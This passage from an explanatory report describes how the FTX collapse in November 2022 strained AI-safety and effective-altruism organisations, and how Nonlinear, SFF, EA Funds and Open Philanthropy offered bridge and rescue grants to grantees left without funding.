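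The next step was usually to stop hiring. If the invented organisation had been about to add two people at a total cost of $20,000 a month, a freeze would keep its runway at five months instead of just over four. To extend the runway beyond five months, the director would have to stop something the organisation was already paying for, which means ranking its projects. Dropping one that costs $20,000 a month would stretch the $500,000 to a little over six months. The ranking has to reflect potential savings as well as merit, because dropping a project with its own donor may save nothing, and dropping one that is nearly finished may save very little.

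Staff need to hear about the problem early enough to look for other jobs, though the people the organisation most wants to keep may find them first. Managers at Effective Ventures struggled to explain the legal risks even to their employees. They worried that sharing their lawyers' advice too widely would lose them the right to keep it from the other side in a lawsuit.

An organisation with five months of cash, for example, would have only four months to raise more if closing properly would cost a month's spending on notice pay and leases. Funders also take time to decide. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* that it did not yet know how far it would raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value for money at which it would still make a grant. It hoped for some clarity in "the next month or so", and thought the change could mean less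 support for many projects or for relatively few. The organisation in this example could use up one of its four months waiting to find out whether an application was worth writing.

### Money given up

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had set aside its $1.25 million FTX grant, announced no cuts. In the second half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant to ARC that was well over that amount. ARC thought the moral question of returning FTX money was more complex for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX, and that had less clear prospects of raising more. It waited until it could see how to return its own grant responsibly, and by 2024 it had paid the money to the FTX estate, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

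The Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley, moved faster. Its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), published eight days after the bankruptcy, announced that the institute was declining its grant and had begun returning everything it had received. The institute had never had any other funding from the FTX Foundation, and the statement did not mention cutting any work. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, also returned all of its FTX money, after settlement proceedings with the estate.

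The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, may have had much more at stake. According to Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse*, FTX paid the center $6.5 million between May and September 2022, more than five times ARC's grant. The evidence for that figure is weak, because the site's own automated check did not find it in the source it cites. If the figure is right, any payment after mid-August fell within the 90-day clawback window. Whether the group ran short depended on how much it had already spent and whether it felt free to spend the rest, and neither is on record.

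*FTX examiner report*, a forum post about an official investigation of the bankruptcy, quotes a total of about $70 million that the estate collected from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. That is not far below the $90 million that the Future Fund reportedly promised and never paid, but the $70 million came from charities of every kind and covers all of FTX's giving. Charities returned much of it long after the winter of 2022. During that winter, the harm came from uncertainty, because directors did not dare to spend the cash they had in the bank.

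### Growth that stopped

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on animal welfare, global health and AI governance, reported little immediate harm. It had been growing fast. *Rethink Priorities’ 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (Greig, 2022) puts the organisation's 2022 spending at about $7.5 million and its permanent staff at 58, including 32 hired that year. Its longtermism department had grown from three people to 19, including fellows and temporary contractors.

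Less than two weeks after the bankruptcy, Rethink Priorities' leaders said publicly that the organisation was financially stable and that they did not plan to lay anyone off or cut salaries. *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* (Rowe, Wildeford and Davis, 2022) explained that three teams had based their strategies partly on FTX money, either for Rethink Priorities or for other groups in the movement. Those teams were General Longtermism, Surveys and Special Projects, which gives administrative support to new projects. The leaders mostly paused further hiring for all three, but continued a Special Projects recruitment round that was already under way because the team needed people to assess and take on new projects. They also postponed advertising some longtermism research jobs from December until later in 2023.

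Some of this stability came from preparation. Rethink Priorities had always treated cryptocurrency pledges as less reliable than other pledges when it forecast its income. In August 2022, its staff ran an exercise in which they imagined losing FTX's money. Rowe and colleagues wrote that they had no inside information and chose the scenario because FTX's funding was large and important to them and because cryptocurrency projects often fail. In hindsight, they thought they could have done more to share their assessment with others.

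The organisation still had a large funding gap, but a gap of this kind is easy to misread. Greig defined it as the money needed to start 2023 with 18 months of reserves. By the same definition, the invented organisation with $500,000 and a $100,000 monthly budget would report a gap of $1.3 million, although it could pay everyone for another five months. Greig gave three versions of the gap:

| Plan for Rethink Priorities | Gap for the whole organisation | Gap for longtermism |
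|---|---|---|
| No growth | $5.3M | $0.7M |
| About 25% growth in 2023 | $8.3M | $1.8M |
| More than doubling over two years | $13.0M | $3.4M |

The fastest growth plan required $7.7 million more than staying the same size, and growth also accounted for most of the longtermism department's gap under that plan. Greig wrote that the organisation had enough runway not to feel "existentially threatened", but that some of its most promising new projects would have to wait for new funders. Nobody lost a job, but these were still losses. They are harder to measure than redundancies because an outsider can't easily tell whether a project that never started would have been any good.

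Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team averaged about five full-time staff and spent roughly $721,000 in the first eleven months of 2022, or about $66,000 a month. According to Rethink Priorities (2022), the team had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023.

The team lost its main purpose. Linch Zhang, who led it, had set it up largely to research "megaprojects", longtermist projects that could each spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One idea was to build shelters to help people survive a global catastrophe. By the end of 2022, Zhang thought fully building the shelters no longer met funders' standards, partly because he now expected advanced AI sooner. The team had planned 20 short studies of possible projects, of about ten hours each, and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed. It was not hiring and was considering whether to keep looking for new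 projects on a smaller scale or to join the organisation's AI governance team.

FTX was only part of the reason for the change. Zhang roughly estimated that the money available to effective altruism had fallen to a quarter of its level at the start of 2022, which he attributed to both the fall in technology shares and the collapse of FTX. His team had also been moving towards smaller projects before November, because good ones were easier to find and some of its members preferred them.

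The same difficulty arises with Conjecture, an alignment company in London that named Bankman-Fried as one of its investors when it launched in spring 2022. The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* puts its venture capital funding at $10 million. Like Anthropic, Conjecture had raised the money by selling shares, so its position differed from that of a charity waiting for a grant.

Twelve days after the bankruptcy, Conjecture (2022) published a review of its first eight months. Conjecture said it would concentrate on one unified research agenda because its funding was limited, though it still thought a broader set of research bets would have given the field a better chance of success. It did not attribute any specific cut to FTX, and wrote that alignment funding was already heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events". Conjecture had also started a product arm,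 Lemma Labs, and wished it had built products and courted venture capitalists sooner. It was advertising at least nine jobs, with applications open until 16 December.

Conjecture also decided that winter not to run another round of Refine, its programme for new independent alignment researchers. The company gave the programme's results, rather than funding, as its reason. Refine had introduced its five participants to the field but had not produced the radically different research agendas it was meant to.

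Conjecture's experience also suggests how much work it can take to "apply elsewhere". Its senior staff had spent far more time than they expected approaching the established alignment funders. The company admitted that for a few months it had put too much effort into making its research easy for funders to understand, which slowed the research down. This was before the collapse, when organisations could still apply to the Future Fund. Afterwards, more organisations were applying to fewer funders.

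### Short of money to operate

Effective Ventures was in much deeper trouble than Rethink Priorities. It had counted on millions of dollars from FTX over the following years, and during 2022 some of its projects had already spent money against FTX grants that had been promised but not paid. This money came from the charity's unallocated general funds. Effective Ventures had no clear procedure for when a project used up its own money.

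Much of the attention went to CEA, to which the Future Fund had promised almost $14 million. It is unclear how much of that had arrived by November, but CEA had certainly received some money from FTX in 2022, since it was one of the two projects that accounted for most of the American charity's later repayment. Treating the whole sum as money CEA never received, as people sometimes do, therefore probably overstates the loss. It also ignores the risk that CEA would have to repay what it had received.

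Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* gives the final cost of the settlement as $26,786,503, equal to everything its two charities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. That is more than three times what Rethink Priorities spent that year. Effective Ventures paid it with money that had come from FTX or that other donors had knowingly allowed it to use for the settlement. But until it reached the settlement in late 2023, donors to any of its projects, even projects that had received nothing from FTX, had reason to wonder whether their gifts would go to FTX's creditors.

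The crisis also exposed how thin the charities' management was. Neither had a chief executive, so their boards made the big decisions. Two of the trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, had to stay out of anything to do with FTX because of their roles at its foundation. The British charity appointed an interim chief executive in November 2022, and the American one did so in January 2023. The charities strengthened the finance team and required projects to hold a minimum runway. For a time, their employees also needed central approval before speaking publicly about FTX. If other exposed organisations received similar legal advice, that winter's public statements probably understate the damage, because groups with reassuring news were freer to share it.

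Bigger reserves would have helped, but a charity that could permanently lose half its income without disruption has probably been holding money that could have done more good elsewhere. Effective Ventures' more avoidable mistake was spending money before it arrived.

Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million in FTX grants and had spent nearly all of it by the time the exchange failed. The money had gone on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a site for technical research discussions) and its shared offices. Lightcone was also converting the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, into a campus for researchers and events. Funders would probably not have backed such a risky project in advance if FTX had not made money seem so plentiful. When FTX failed, Lightcone had a large mortgage and was committed to construction work it could not easily stop.

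Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023, after paying its renovation bills, and it stayed in the red until around the third quarter. It spent about $10.5 million in the year to mid-2023, including $6.25 million on the campus, though roughly half of the campus spending was recovered through a higher property value. It planned to spend about $3 million over the next year, after rental income. Much of that drop came from the renovation nearing its end, so not all of the reduction was forced by FTX. But Lightcone also said it had made very large cuts, and it had closed its shared offices.

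Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, appealed for $3 million to $6 million in mid-2023. Habryka, in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, gave a rough breakdown of the costs:

| Expected cost over twelve months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Mortgage interest and upkeep of the campus | $1.7M |
| Core salaries | $1.5M |
| Books, a conference, research prizes and similar projects | $0.5M |
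| Returning money to FTX's creditors | $0 to $4M |

The amount Lightcone might repay was uncertain by more than the rest of its budget. Habryka thought Lightcone morally owed about $1.5 million, but did not know what it owed legally. He asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills.

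These fixed costs left Lightcone few possible cuts to rank. The invented director could gain a month by dropping a project, but Lightcone had to pay interest on its mortgage whether or not it printed books or held a conference. When a reader asked what an extra donation would achieve, Habryka answered that this year it would affect whether Lightcone survived more than it would affect any particular programme. If the appeal fell well short, he expected to rent out more of the inn to guests. In the worst case Lightcone would default on its loan and sell the property, which he thought would be slow and "would really hurt". The lender, Jaan Tallinn, was also Lightcone's second-biggest funder, so he would have had his own reasons to avoid a forced sale.

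## Bridge grants and mutual aid from smaller funders

On Sunday 13 November 2022, two days after the bankruptcy filing, a small non-profit called Nonlinear offered emergency money to people who had been counting on Future Fund grants. Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022), in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, modelled the programme on Fast Grants, which had paid for Covid research within days of an application. The application form took under ten minutes, and the bridge grants, each less than $10,000, were meant to support people until a larger funder decided. Open Philanthropy, in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, published three days later, set a target of six weeks for requests that were not urgent.

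Nonlinear funded the emergency grants from its operating budget, its staff's own money and contributions from a few outside donors who earned to give. The Future Fund had listed a $250,000 grant to Nonlinear. Minh Nguyen, a Nonlinear intern, counted it as lost, but others on the forum wrote as if Nonlinear had received it. Drew Spartz, who helped launch the emergency grants, promised that no Future Fund money would go into them. Some commenters questioned whether Nonlinear could be trusted, citing reports that it had mistreated staff. Nonlinear disputed those reports.

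Nguyen also gave the only figures on the scheme's progress. By 4 December, about 40 people or projects had applied, and Nonlinear had approved roughly ten of the most urgent requests. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week, and one needed it in less than three days. Kat Woods, who handled the applications, planned to give away a six-figure sum in total, with priority for personal emergencies and work that would otherwise stop. Nguyen was defending his employer and had spoken to Woods at length only once, but he had little reason to misreport the number of applications. Nonlinear later closed the scheme and does not seem to have published the number or total value of its grants.

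Nonlinear's figure of 40 is one of the few counts of people in financial trouble that winter. It is probably too low, because some people would not have known about the offer or would have been put off by the comments or the $10,000 limit. Still, the Future Fund had made well over a hundred grants of under $50,000. If most of those recipients had been about to run out of money, Nonlinear would probably have heard from more than 40 of them in three weeks.

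One reader asked whether the emergency money might end up with FTX's creditors. Suppose a group had received $100 from the Future Fund and spent $50, and Nonlinear then gave it $10. If the bankruptcy estate demanded the full $100, it could presumably take the $10 too. Others answered that a lawsuit would take months or years, while a bridge grant would be spent within weeks. The estate also had much bigger recipients to pursue first, and it had nothing to claw back from people who had never been paid.

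### Jobs, advice and private donors

Some of the help was non-financial. *FTX-collapse-related resources*, an index on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a post on community support from 10 November, a peer support network from 14 November, and notes on the legal position from 13 and 24 November.

A job-matching service followed on 21 November. In *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*, High Impact Professionals (2022) asked grantees to join a directory with their background, interests and availability. It then looked for suitable roles for them, and they could choose how widely it shared their details. For grantees who had permanently lost their funding, a job was a longer-term solution than a bridge grant, but other organisations in the movement had just stopped hiring. One person who applied in October to work for a city's effective altruism group learned in early December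 that the group had put the job on hold for lack of funding.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who had run a small grants programme, tried to organise private donors. He thought it was an unusually good time to give. For the past year, FTX had funded promising projects so quickly that other donors struggled to find any to support, and now good charities were close to collapse for lack of fairly small sums. He still expected to fill no more than "a few percent of the hole".

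Alexander directed donors who could give more than $250,000 to Open Philanthropy, and everyone else to Nonlinear. Open Philanthropy had set that threshold because it could not handle more correspondence. Donors could either contribute to its own effort or, if the applicants agreed, see particular kinds of applications. Alexander said that former Future Fund staff were advising Open Philanthropy, and that he still trusted them and considered them the experts on the charities FTX had funded. Their help was valuable because they had already assessed these projects, including the regrants missing from the public list.

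Alexander also warned donors that the rescue's funders wanted not only to do as much good as possible, as usual, but also to show that people could take a job in the movement without suddenly losing their funding. He expected them to save some projects that would not normally have met their standards. He thought this was honourable, but told donors who did not care about the movement's reputation to choose their own charities.

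Another forum user doubted that every project deserved saving. Some had started only because FTX had so much money, and might close within a year or two even if rescued. On this view, a donor should ask whether a project would still be worth funding in a movement with less money. The same user saw a separate case for helping people who had quit their jobs because they expected a grant. That seems right, because a person who resigned because of a promise has a claim to some help even if the project was never very good, and supporting one person for two months costs far less than keeping an organisation open.

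Small donors had no easy way to make these judgements. One person suggested a public register where projects left without funding could describe their work and say how much they needed, but worried that inexperienced donors would choose badly and that decisions about people in trouble were too sensitive to make in public. *Crowdfunding to rescue FTX grants* proposed a general appeal on 15 November. It attracted almost no interest, and the main reply was a link to Open Philanthropy's application form.

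### Faster grants for organisations

Organisations could ask for larger sums from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but its regular round that autumn came too early for most of them. Applications were due on 30 August (SFF, *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2022), ten weeks before the Future Fund stopped paying.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also had a faster route, called Speculation Grants, in which volunteers each had a budget to give away between rounds. After many organisations asked for quick funding, SFF advertised the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum for the first time in early December. *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* puts the combined budget of some 20 volunteers at about $10 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Tallinn had decided to double the budgets in response to the sudden need.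 If the $10 million included that increase, about $5 million was new.

Even this may not have been extra money for the field. One forum user understood that SFF was bringing forward a larger part of what it would have given in the next round, not increasing its main budget. That would still have helped a charity about to miss payroll, but it would have left less for spring applicants.

The volunteers had an incentive to choose well, because their budgets grew if the next regular round rated their grants highly. A reader pointed out that this could also reward them for funding harmful projects. If a bad result could not count below zero, a volunteer who wanted a bigger budget would gain from funding a project with a 10% chance of looking brilliant in the next round and a larger chance of doing serious harm by accident, even if the project was harmful on average. The objection applied to the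 programme in any year, but volunteers deciding in a hurry had less time to notice such risks.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could at best pay within a week of a request. But under the timetable in its *Application Announcement* for the next round, most groups that asked before 23 January 2023 would have a decision by 7 February and their expedited money by 14 March. A group that lost its funding in November could therefore wait four months. SFF could also pay only charities and projects hosted by charities, which ruled out most independent researchers.

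It is unclear how much of the $10 million went to former Future Fund grantees. The programme continued after the crisis, and by February 2025 it had about 40 volunteers and $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

### The pause at EA Funds

Independent researchers would normally have turned to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), while people running groups and community projects would have gone to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF). In early December, reports spread on the forum that EAIF had stopped making new grants and paying those it had already approved.

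High Impact Engineers, which helps engineers find work that does more good, was one of the affected groups. EAIF had approved its grant in September. Around mid-November, the group heard that Effective Ventures, the charity behind EAIF, had paused its grantmaking and payments. About two weeks later, Effective Ventures confirmed that the grant would go ahead, and the group signed a grant agreement. In early December, the group heard that the finance team had delayed the payment again, but got no further explanation.

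Caleb Parikh, who ran EAIF's parent organisation, EA Funds, replied that it was still assessing applications and paying grantees, but more slowly than usual, especially for large grants. He said anyone who needed a decision within two weeks could email him with "URGENT" in the subject line. His reply and the engineers' account could both be true if Effective Ventures stopped payments in mid-November and restarted them slowly around the end of the month. In that case, the full stop lasted roughly two weeks, and delays continued well into December. Another person waiting for money reported that Effective Ventures had by then resolved the problem.

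Forum users looked for an official explanation and found none. The most likely cause is Effective Ventures' own exposure to FTX. Its staff were still working out how much FTX money it held and might have to repay. This could have affected EAIF even if it had not lost a grant itself, because it relied on the same finance team and lawyers as projects that had.

A forum user described a worst case in which the estate might be able to demand everything Effective Ventures had received from FTX companies since 2018, if those companies had been insolvent all along. American bankruptcy law protects some charitable gifts, but only those from individuals, and much of this money came from companies. If the demand exceeded the charity's unrestricted cash, creditors might also try to take money donated for EA Funds, unless Effective Ventures had kept it legally separate. The user did not claim this was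 likely, but decided not to donate through Effective Ventures that year. Effective Ventures maintained that both its charities were solvent and would remain so without the FTX money.

The pause probably affected LTFF grantees too. EA Funds ran both LTFF and EAIF within Effective Ventures, and the engineers' message described a pause by Effective Ventures as a whole. Parikh was also replying on behalf of all of EA Funds. But no LTFF grantee seems to have publicly described a stopped payment, and LTFF's grants were mostly small, so Effective Ventures may have paid them sooner.

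LTFF does not appear to have set up a special scheme for Future Fund grantees, who could apply in the ordinary way. It was already stretched. In 2020, it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 and made 263 worth about $9.1 million. Most of the people judging these applications had other jobs, and several left the fund over those years to concentrate on their other work, so a bigger budget alone would not have sped up the reviews.

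### What $10,000 could buy

A grant just under Nonlinear's limit would have lasted very different lengths of time depending on who received it.

| Use | Cost | How long $10,000 would last |
|---|---|---|
| Korbinian Kettnaker's living stipend at Cambridge | about $22,000 a year | 5 months |
| His stipend and tuition together | about $56,000 a year | 9 weeks |
| Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team | about $66,000 a month | 4 or 5 days |
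| The invented organisation with a $100,000 monthly budget | $100,000 a month | 3 days |

Nine weeks was long enough for an individual with rent due to get an answer from Open Philanthropy or find a job. An organisation of any size could have used the money to fly someone home or finish one small project, but it would still have needed other funding for its whole payroll.

The extra time a bridge grant provided was also less useful to people who already had some. Kettnaker's college had already given him until the end of January, and a bridge grant in November would have run out at about the same date. A few thousand dollars could not have replaced the employment contract that the founder of the Altruistic Agency needed to live in Belgium. Bridge grants worked best for people who had a good chance of a larger grant but no savings to live on while they waited.

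The sums were small compared with the losses. Nonlinear's first ten or so grants came to less than about $100,000, or roughly 0.1% of the $90 million that the Future Fund reportedly left unpaid. If all 40 applicants had received the maximum, the total would have been under $400,000, or less than 0.5%. Open Philanthropy later spent about twice that, $753,162, on helping individual grantees change careers. SFF's $10 million was about 11% of the unpaid sum, but any charity could compete for it, whether or not it had lost FTX money.

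These percentages understate how useful Nonlinear's effort was, because much of the $90 million was not due for months or years. For somebody who needed an answer in three days, $5,000 that week would have helped more than a much larger grant in March.

The smaller funders soon began referring people elsewhere. When Nonlinear closed its scheme, it told applicants to try Open Philanthropy or SFF. SFF did not usually fund individuals, and a forum user suggested that they try Nonlinear or Open Philanthropy. When people came to EA Funds because of the crash, Parikh referred them to Open Philanthropy's emergency programme. By the end of December, most people who needed more than a few weeks' money had little choice but to apply to that programme.

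## Open Philanthropy's emergency process for stranded grantees

Open Philanthropy began taking applications from Future Fund grantees on 16 November 2022, six days after the fund's team resigned. Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy posted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum. The call covered AI risk, biosecurity and the longtermist community, the three areas in which Open Philanthropy had just paused most new grants while it reconsidered its funding bar.

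### Who could apply

Grantees could apply if the Future Fund had not paid them everything it had committed, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from anyone whose funding the collapse had disrupted in some other way, such as a person waiting for money from a Future Fund grantee that had planned to pass on part of its grant.

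Open Philanthropy did not yet know how it would treat requests from people who already had their FTX money, or whether the law would let them return it. If a researcher still held $100,000 from FTX, and Open Philanthropy gave her another $100,000 so that she could return it, her research would continue as before and the new money would in effect go to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply if in doubt, but warned them not to assume they would get anything. Staff gave the same advice to organisations that were reluctant to pay salaries with money the estate might reclaim.

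Grantees with plenty of money left could apply too. One asked whether the programme was only for urgent cases, and a staff member replied that any affected grantee working in the three areas was welcome to apply.

Grantees outside those areas were in a weaker position. A staff member who worked on global health thought that only a small proportion of the Future Fund's grantees fell under global health or animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had already contacted the likely fits it knew of, and any it had missed could use the same form. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* describes a grantee with no obvious place in the scheme. The Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, an Indian group that supports online education for children who excel in maths and science, had expected several years of funding from the Future Fund. It learned of the collapse from the forum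 and began looking for other donors.

### The form and the queue

The application form was very short. According to one applicant, people were told to attach whatever they had sent to the Future Fund and not to write anything new. The form initially had two boxes for describing the grant, one for under 20 words and one for under 150, but both were removed within days. The applicant guessed that staff would ask for more detail later if they needed it.

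This saved time for people who were short of it, but it also meant that staff started from proposals written for a different funder. The Future Fund had asked applicants how much they could spend "at maximum scale", and some had answered on that basis. The first form had no obvious place for a group to say that it could have survived on a third of its old budget.

Open Philanthropy promised priority to applicants who were short of time and whose work seemed "highly likely" to meet its new standard. If staff were unsure about an application, they would try to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if there wasn't one. But they might take longer, because they were still deciding where the standard should be. This process worked worst for applicants with urgent needs and borderline projects, who could be told to wait even if they had only a month's rent left.

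Six weeks from the day of the call was 28 December. Karnofsky (2023) says in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that the general pause ended at about the same time, once staff had enough guidance on the new bar. So applicants who were in no hurry could expect an answer at about the time Open Philanthropy knew what standard to apply.

### The same bar, with an allowance for continuity

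Open Philanthropy intended to judge each application by the same standard as any other longtermist proposal, which was whether the work was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. Applicants were not entitled to replacement funding because the Future Fund had broken a promise to them. Open Philanthropy expected its funding bar to rise, and warned that some applications, "possibly a sizeable fraction of them", would fail.

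The one concession was that staff would consider the benefits of stability and continuity. If a project with three employees closed, they would take other jobs, and anyone restarting it would have to recruit and train a new team. Funding that project would therefore achieve a little more than funding an equally good plan for a new one, and staff could approve it even if its plan were slightly weaker. Open Philanthropy did not say how much weight continuity would get.

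People had been arguing about this since before the call. On 10 November, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had written that it would consider FTX grantees in its focus areas alongside its other opportunities. Commenting on Open Philanthropy's statement the next morning, a forum user named Jakob argued that it should spend considerably more than usual for about a year. He recalled that Open Philanthropy had complained for years of a shortage of good projects that were ready to start. The stranded projects, he argued, had already started, had large gaps in their budgets, and had been vetted by people Open Philanthropy trusted, so they might even need less checking than a new applicant.

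Jakob also wanted Open Philanthropy to act as an "insurer of last resort". He argued that founders who lost their funding overnight might leave the movement or choose safer projects next time, and that future founders would be watching how the movement treated the current ones.

James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had approved these projects by the standards of early 2022, when much more money was available, so its approval was little evidence that they were still worth funding. He also doubted the case for bridge grants, because technology shares were down and a recession was likely, and new funders might not appear for years. He argued that if the weakest fifth of the fund's projects did not merit support, the movement should let them close, and he suggested three-month exit grants to help their staff move on.

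Suppose a project costs $20,000 a month. An exit grant costs $60,000 and a year's rescue costs $240,000, so each rescue costs an extra $180,000. If one in three rescued projects later finds another funder, the extra cost is $540,000 per surviving project. The funder also gets some work from all three projects during the year, but the rescues only make sense if that work and the one survivor are together worth more than whatever else the $540,000 could have funded. Jakob and Ozden differed mainly in how good they expected the typical Future Fund project to be, and how likely they thought it was to find another funder.

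Another commenter, Denkenberger, questioned whether the bar had to rise much, since the movement might reasonably keep spending at the 2022 rate if it could expect to attract more billionaires. Jakob argued that an extra dollar should now achieve more than before, because the movement had lost money but still had the same people and ideas. Jakob also argued that a funder that expects its bar to fall next year should lower it now, because otherwise it turns down good projects this year and funds worse ones later. By this reasoning, a funder's best forecast of its future bar is always its present one. Jakob accepted that a large, unexpected loss would still push the bar up somewhat.

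To choose among the projects, he proposed asking the old Future Fund team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those. Zachary Rudolph suggested sorting by need first. He wanted a rapid review of organisations that had got most of their money from the Future Fund, and emergency grants for the most promising before their employees accepted other jobs. He compared this to the countries that subsidised wages during the pandemic to keep workers attached to their employers, whereas the United States relied on unemployment insurance.

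Ozden had the stronger argument about vetting, at least for regrants. The Future Fund had checked its open-call applications fairly thoroughly, so a later funder could learn something from the result. But many of the newest unpaid commitments were regrants, which had received a much lighter review, so a later funder had little to rely on beyond the regrantor's judgement.

Open Philanthropy's rule was closer to Ozden's position than to Jakob's, although its allowance for continuity matched part of Jakob's argument. Open Philanthropy did take advice from former Future Fund staff. Karnofsky later explained that it also included a number of grants by FTX-linked funders in the ranking of past grants it used to set its new bar. Its staff therefore compared some of the FTX-linked grants directly with Open Philanthropy's own.

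### Why it would not insure against clawbacks

A reader of the call asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered guaranteeing to cover any clawback. The reader thought this might be cheap and would save many people from worrying and from hoarding money they could have used. A staff member replied that "for various reasons" Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer anything like this, and encouraged people worried about clawbacks to apply anyway.

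The staff member did not list the reasons, but other readers suggested some. One was that insurance can attract lawsuits. If a student with no insurance carelessly breaks your leg, you probably won't sue, since the student could not pay. If the student is insured, suing becomes worthwhile, and you have less reason to settle for a small sum. FTX's lawyers would have made the same calculation about a grantee with $20,000 in savings and a promise from a foundation worth billions. Another reader suspected that an explicit public promise would be legally unworkable, or at least much riskier than a quiet one.

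The reader who used the broken leg as an example still saw some merit in the idea. If a grantee holds $100,000 and there is a one in five chance that the estate demands it back, a guarantee has an expected cost of $20,000. If the guarantee makes a demand three times as likely, the expected cost rises to $60,000, which is still less than the $100,000 needed to replace the whole grant. On these invented figures, a funder willing to replace FTX money outright would have saved by insuring it instead, but the extra $40,000 would have gone to FTX's creditors, and the grantee would have had to deal with more lawyers.

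Some grantees also felt a moral duty to return money that no court would order them to repay. These voluntary returns are harder to insure because the grantee decides whether to make them, and giving money back is easier when a funder covers the loss. The same reader suggested a matching rule, under which the funder would contribute only as much as the grantee returned from their own pocket. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have adopted any version of this rule.

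### Outside donors

Open Philanthropy cited "logistical reasons" for its $250,000 minimum for outside donors. A donor with $10,000 might need as many emails as one with $250,000, it would take 25 such donors to raise the same sum, and staff were already behind on applications. Stern was less strict in a comment, inviting donors who could give six figures or more and adding that staff might have to prioritize larger or earlier offers.

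Stern also warned in the comment that people who contributed directly to Open Philanthropy's effort would be "effectively funging us", meaning that their money would replace money Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent itself. If it had already decided to fund a $300,000 project and a donor gave $300,000 to the effort, the project would get the same amount as before, and Open Philanthropy would have $300,000 left for something else. That was fine for donors who trusted its choices, but those who wanted to save a project it might reject had to ask to see applications directly.

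### One grantmaker, three months

Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had only begun making grants that autumn, handled much of the work on AI safety applications. She was soon working full-time on what she called "FTXFF bailout grants", and did not return to a more normal programme until about late January 2023. Most of the applicants she assessed were professors who ran university research groups, and few were independent organisations started by effective altruists. This mix probably reflects her remit as much as it reflects who had lost funding, since separate teams at Open Philanthropy handled biosecurity and community-building.

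In the winter of 2022, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, had one person working mainly on technical safety research, and she spent nearly three months on commitments that the Future Fund could not honour. Three people had worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants until 2021, when all of them left for other roles. One of them, Nick Beckstead, went on to run the Future Fund. Karnofsky then looked after the larger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones, until he turned to other work and she moved to community-building full-time.

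Cotra started recruiting for her team only after the emergency applications were mostly done, and her first colleague did not join until October 2023. In the meantime, she put off opening general calls for technical safety proposals because she could not have kept up with the replies.

### What it paid out

The clearest result is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy gave individual Future Fund grantees for what it called career transition plans. It classed the money as community-building and did not say how many people received it. If each person received $25,000, the median size of an AI safety grant from LTFF, there were about 30 recipients. At $10,000 each, there were about 75. Open Philanthropy last changed the amount in March 2024, sixteen months after the call.

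These grants resemble Ozden's proposal, though he had three months in mind and Open Philanthropy did not publish how long its grants lasted. Some organisations and university groups received support closer to a rescue. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for research led by Tom Goldstein on how neural networks generalise to examples unlike those they trained on. It attributed the grant to the FTX call, which was still open.

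A third grant probably belongs with these two. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records $342,645 for Lionel Levine, the mathematician to whom the Future Fund had promised $1.5 million through Cornell. The entry does not mention FTX, so the only evidence of a connection is the recipient and the subject. If the grant was a replacement, it came to 23% of the original. Open Philanthropy may have cut the project's budget sharply, or the Future Fund may have paid part of its grant before it collapsed.

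| Grant | Amount | Link to the FTX call |
|---|---|---|
| Career transitions for individuals | $753,162 | Stated by Open Philanthropy |
| University of Maryland, over three years | $350,000 | Stated by Open Philanthropy |
| Subtotal | $1,103,162 | |
| Cornell University | $342,645 | Inferred from the recipient |
| Total including Cornell | $1,445,807 | |

The larger total is less than 2% of the $90 million that the Future Fund reportedly left unpaid, and the two university grants together are about 4% of the $17 million that AI safety may have lost. These percentages understate the rescue because the table leaves out most of it. Open Philanthropy noted that many recipients, including organisations, appear elsewhere in its grants database, and their entries do not necessarily mention FTX. The table has no grants for biosecurity or to community organisations, and a full-time grantmaker is unlikely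 to have spent nearly three months on only two university grants. The true total is probably several times larger, but no published source shows whether it is closer to $5 million or $20 million.

Berger listed the programme among the highlights of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grantmaking without giving an amount. About five months after the call, a forum user asked how many grants the programme had produced and how much they were worth, but got no public answer. Open Philanthropy has not published the number of applications either, so outsiders cannot work out what fraction failed.

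## Open Philanthropy raises its funding bar, November 2022 to January 2023

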